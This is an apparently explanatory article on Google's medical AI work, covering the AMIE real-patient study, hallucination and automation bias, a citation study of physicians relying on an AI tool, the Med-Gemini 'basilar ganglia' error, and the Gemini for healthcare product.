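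Each patient had booked an urgent but non-emergency appointment. Up to five days beforehand, they described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, and it suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those saw the doctor. Every patient used AMIE, so the study has no comparison group.

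A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat met any of these criteria. As with Med-PaLM, a single clinician made each judgement, but this clinician could ask the patient questions and correct mistakes.

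The supervisors sometimes had to add something, and the preprint describes three cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it referred to a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which summarised the Lancet version, reported that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. For a hospital that wants to run AMIE without a physician watching, those three to six chats are more informative than the fact that no chat was stopped.

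The absence of stops among 98 patients also does not rule out a stop rate of about 3%. If a stop happens with probability p in each chat, the chance of seeing none in n independent chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 98 patients, this is about 3.1%. If 3% of chats needed a stop, about one study in 20 of this size would still have none. A clinic that held 10,000 such chats a year could then have around 300 that a supervisor ought to stop.

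Even this limit applies only to patients like those in the study. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not speak English as their primary language. Participants needed a computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. The chat revealed that two of them had a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that was missing from their booking, so a clinic using AMIE routinely could not rely on its booking system to exclude such patients.

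AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first choice was right for 55. Three internists established the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later, but for 52 patients no diagnostic test had confirmed it. The patients' doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the final diagnoses used to judge it.

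Three clinicians rated each case this time, without knowing whether a plan came from AMIE or the doctor. Their ratings did not differ significantly for safety or the quality of the diagnoses, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, pointed out that AMIE could not examine patients or see their records.

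They also acknowledged that without a comparison group the study could not show how effective AMIE was relative to usual care. Google's October post announcing the study had a bolder headline, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study's evidence on relationships came from surveys and interviews. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, according to Live Well News. That is encouraging for a first trial, but feeling better prepared may not lead a doctor to treat the patient better.

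Google has started a randomised controlled trial with Included Health, an American provider of online care, that could address this. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. It will compare Google's AI with standard practice for patients across the United States. Google has since confirmed the launch, but there seem to be no published results yet. Schaekermann and Chen gave no target number of patients. By the rule of three, the researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a serious problem to put the likely rate of such problems below one in 1,000.

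## Invented content and misplaced trust

Clinicians who rate a chatbot's answers for a study know they are supposed to look for mistakes, but a busy doctor reading a neatly drafted note has less time to look for them and less reason to expect any. Researchers use "hallucination" for output that is plausible but false, and "overtrust" for relying on a system more than its tests justify. Corrado discussed both problems when he spoke to GV in 2023, though he used neither word.

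Corrado used the word "groundedness" for how closely a system sticks to the facts, and he wanted people to be able to measure it. He worried that a system helping to write a document might add "noise or new ideas" unrelated to the patient. He didn't think doctors could yet have such a tool draft a medical note and "imagine that everything that's in there is actually going to be factual". He said the tool might turn out not to be grounded enough for some uses.

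AI output can also match its source and still be wrong. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital group Providence, gave an example in The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). Someone had accidentally recorded a positive cancer result as negative in a patient's note, and AI tools that read the note repeated the mistake. Checking their output against that note would not have revealed the error.

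### Cited evidence or a separate auditor

One of the GV hosts asked whether a model should learn to cite its sources or whether developers should add a separate system to do it. Corrado described these as two ends of a spectrum. At one end, the model cites evidence and shows its reasoning as it works. At the other, developers train the model to get the right answer, and a separate "auditor" then analyses how it reached the answer and what evidence supports it.

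He found the separate auditor "comforting" for the time being, but he expected conversational systems to prevail. A doctor who reads chest X-rays with an AI system will want to ask follow-up questions, and the designers of an auditor can't foresee every kind of explanation a case might need. A conversational system can attempt any of them, and the user can then decide whether the answer makes sense and the evidence is there.

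Corrado may well be right about what people will want to use, but asking the model follow-up questions is a weak safeguard. Doctors often consult a tool because they are unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a bad explanation. The explanation also comes from the same model that made the mistake, so it gives the doctor nothing independent to check. Corrado's radiology example avoids some of this problem because the system marks a suspicious patch on the image, and the radiologist can look at the patch and disagree.

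The wording of a question can also change the answer, so a follow-up question could expose a mistake or introduce one. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, showed a rib X-ray to MedGemma, a newer Google health model. When she included the patient's age and sex, the model identified the problem. When she asked only what the same image showed, it reported that the chest was normal.

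Shah told The Verge that Providence already uses "confabulation alerts" and that he would like one AI model to check another's output and hide or flag the doubtful parts. Jonathan Chen, a physician at Stanford, replied that AI checks on AI are still imperfect. A checker trained on similar text may have learned the same errors, but a hospital can measure its sensitivity and specificity in detecting invented statements.

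### How doctors responded to citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) tested a design close to Corrado's first. Its system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to what it found. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

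Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers, about 51%, and overturned 23 of their 521 right ones, about 4%. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look, since the doctors always answered unaided first and no comparison group reconsidered without CORA.

The results differ sharply according to whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

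| Who was right at first | What the doctor then did | Saw support in a source | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The doctors had looked at the evidence and found it satisfactory, as Corrado hoped users would, but most of those in the bottom row still gave up a correct answer. The numbers in that row are small, so the true rate at which doctors give up a correct answer when they see apparent support could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. The researchers also did not assign persuasive sources at random, so doctors who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support.

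Even so, the citations helped indicate whether an answer was right. When most of the doctors rating a question saw support in at least one source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. It is sensible to trust a supported answer more, but doing so also makes it harder to reject the occasional one that is wrong.

The doctors lost more marks by staying wrong when CORA had the right answer (61 decisions) than by abandoning a right answer when CORA was wrong (17). The counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time by itself, so the doctors did worse with its help than it did alone. On an exam, more trust would have raised their scores. But an exam counts every error equally, and in a clinic one abandoned diagnosis of melanoma could matter more than many corrected answers about acne.

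The study probably also made the doctors more careful than usual, because Chanda and colleagues had them rate every source and repeated the instruction to judge the support separately from the answer. Few doctors would check each citation like that on an ordinary working day.

### The "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024, Google published a paper on Med-Gemini that included a report the model had written from a head CT scan. Corrado and Barral showed the same example in their post announcing the model. The example was meant to impress, because Med-Gemini had found an old infarct, an area of tissue killed by a lost blood supply, that the original radiologist had missed. But the model placed the infarct in the "left basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help control movement. The basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem, and doctors typically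 treat a problem there very differently from one in the basal ganglia.

Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, noticed the error and reported it to Google on LinkedIn and to the paper's authors directly. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the post without telling readers, and employees told Moore that the error was a typo. After he objected publicly, the company restored "basilar" and added a caption. It called the word "a common mis-transcription" that the model had learned from its training data and said that the report's meaning was unchanged. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its story in 2025. Corrado co-signed the post, but there is no public record of whether he was involved in the edits.

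Google's explanation is plausible. Corrado had told GV that machine-learning systems are "fundamentally based on imitation" and reproduce whatever patterns are in their data, which would include people's mistakes. A specialist would probably have guessed what the report meant. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely a hallucination than a typo, but he considered its consequences more important than what it was called. The report was only partly grounded because it described a real infarct but gave a nonexistent name for its location.

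The critics' stronger point is that so many people missed the error. The paper had more than 50 authors, medical professionals reviewed it before publication, and Google picked this example to show readers. If they could all overlook a nonexistent body part, a radiologist near the end of a shift could too. Shah said he didn't trust "our humans to review" such errors, at least not at every level.

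He described how doctors' attention fades. Suppose a tool turns a doctor's shorthand, "ASA 325 mg qd", into a plain instruction to take aspirin every day. After enough correct translations, the doctor stops reading them and won't notice when the tool takes "ASA" to mean an anaesthesia assessment. Chen called this automation bias, the tendency to miss errors in a system that is usually right.

Google's first correction was arguably worse than the mistake, because for a time the post's example of the model's output included a phrase the model hadn't written. Google later agreed publicly that it was important to show "how the model actually operates."

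The dispute over two letters also drew attention away from a less flattering result in the same post. Corrado and Barral wrote that evaluators judged "more than half" of Med-Gemini's CT reports would lead to the same care recommendations as a radiologist's, so a large minority might not. They also said that more real-world research was needed to ensure consistent quality.

### Limits, off-label use and overselling

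Corrado told GV that doctors need to know how developers built a tool, which uses they have tested, and what it looks like when it fails. He quoted his colleague Karen DeSalvo, who says that health care "moves at the speed of trust". He was heartened that people changed their minds about AI faster than he expected once they could try it and question its results. He thought familiarity made the tools more useful and more robust. Shah's aspirin example suggests that familiarity can also make doctors less careful.

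Corrado was most surprised by how freely doctors used AI outside its intended use. He had imagined that they would keep to the purpose the developers described, but monitoring after release showed them trying it on other things. He compared this with off-label prescribing, in which a doctor gives a drug to an age group that wasn't in the trial, or for a slightly different condition. He said it had been "naive" to think that developers could state how to use a system and get "100% adherence", and that they should either support doctors who explore other uses or build guardrails that detect those uses.

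The comparison makes off-label AI sound safer than it is. Doctors who prescribe an established drug off label can draw on years of experience with its side effects, but an AI system may give no sign that a case is outside its range. Corrado said that current systems do well on familiar cases but might behave unpredictably on unusual ones, which are more common in off-label use. Off-label use is even harder to prevent with a language model, because users can ask it anything.

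A test before release should therefore include some of the misuse that developers can foresee. In a prospective study, researchers could record what doctors ask the tool to do and include patients just outside the group it is meant for. They could also plant known errors in drafts, with safeguards for patients, and count how many the doctors catch in the first week and again after several months. Corrado didn't propose these tests, but he and Barral wrote that medical models need evaluation "with human experts in the loop" as well as in isolation.

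A hypothetical example shows why the second count matters. Suppose a tool drafts 10,000 notes, 5% of them contain an invented fact, and doctors catch 90% of those. Fifty bad notes get through. A better version invents facts in only 1% of notes, but doctors have come to rely on it and now catch 40% of the bad ones. Sixty get through, even though a test of the tool alone would show an 80% drop in bad notes.

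Overselling can raise doctors' trust in a system before they have tried it. Asked what to worry about over the next ten years, Corrado warned, without naming anyone, of "misunderstandings about what a system can and should do" and of people who "oversell or aggrandize" technology before it is ready. He wanted open scientific measurement to keep such claims in check.

### Gemini for healthcare

Gemini for healthcare, which Google Cloud launched in November 2026, does some work of the kind that worried Corrado. It draws on the separate record, billing and insurance systems that hospitals and insurers already use. It is available only in preview and only in the United States, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*.

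HelenTech's *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表。米国でプレビュー版を提供開始* (2026), written in Japanese, gives the fullest account of Gemini for healthcare's paperwork tasks. The product summarises a patient's history, separates current problems from resolved ones, and flags conflicting entries about medicines. Before an appointment, it lists recent events and unfinished tests. It also assembles the evidence for prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments, and drafts an appeal if the insurer refuses. For insurers, it presents each request alongside their medical policy for a human reviewer to assess.

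Hospitals have good reason to want this. Gioino cited the American Medical Association's estimate that each physician completes about 40 prior authorisations a week, which take around 13 hours of physician and staff time.

The main safeguards are citations and human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google’s Gemini for healthcare puts focus ‘back on human health’* that each answer cites its source and that the product can read patient records but not change them. A nurse can check a doubtful allergy against its source, but an allergy missing from the summary has no citation to check. Google Cloud similarly told Healthcare Dive that citing sources helps against hallucination, while omissions call for separate evaluation and human feedback. Read-only access also offers limited protection if a hurried doctor copies a wrong summary into the record.

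One error rate could not describe every installation. Customers can choose models from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, and the product sends simple administrative tasks to cheaper models. Pennic (2026) noted in *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer* that customers can also write their own "skills", the instructions for a particular job. A hospital that writes its own skill creates a new use that needs its own test.

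Google seems to have published no rates of invented facts or omissions for the product, and no figures on how many mistakes staff catch. The most prominent number at the launch came from Kurian, who wrote that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week "manually reconciling information". HelenTech, however, described the underlying survey, by Google Cloud and the Harris Poll, as covering record-keeping and administrative work in general. Under either description, the figure doesn't measure time saved by the product. The hospitals in the preview could estimate the error rates by comparing a random sample of summaries with the full records, although that would take some of the staff time they hope to save.
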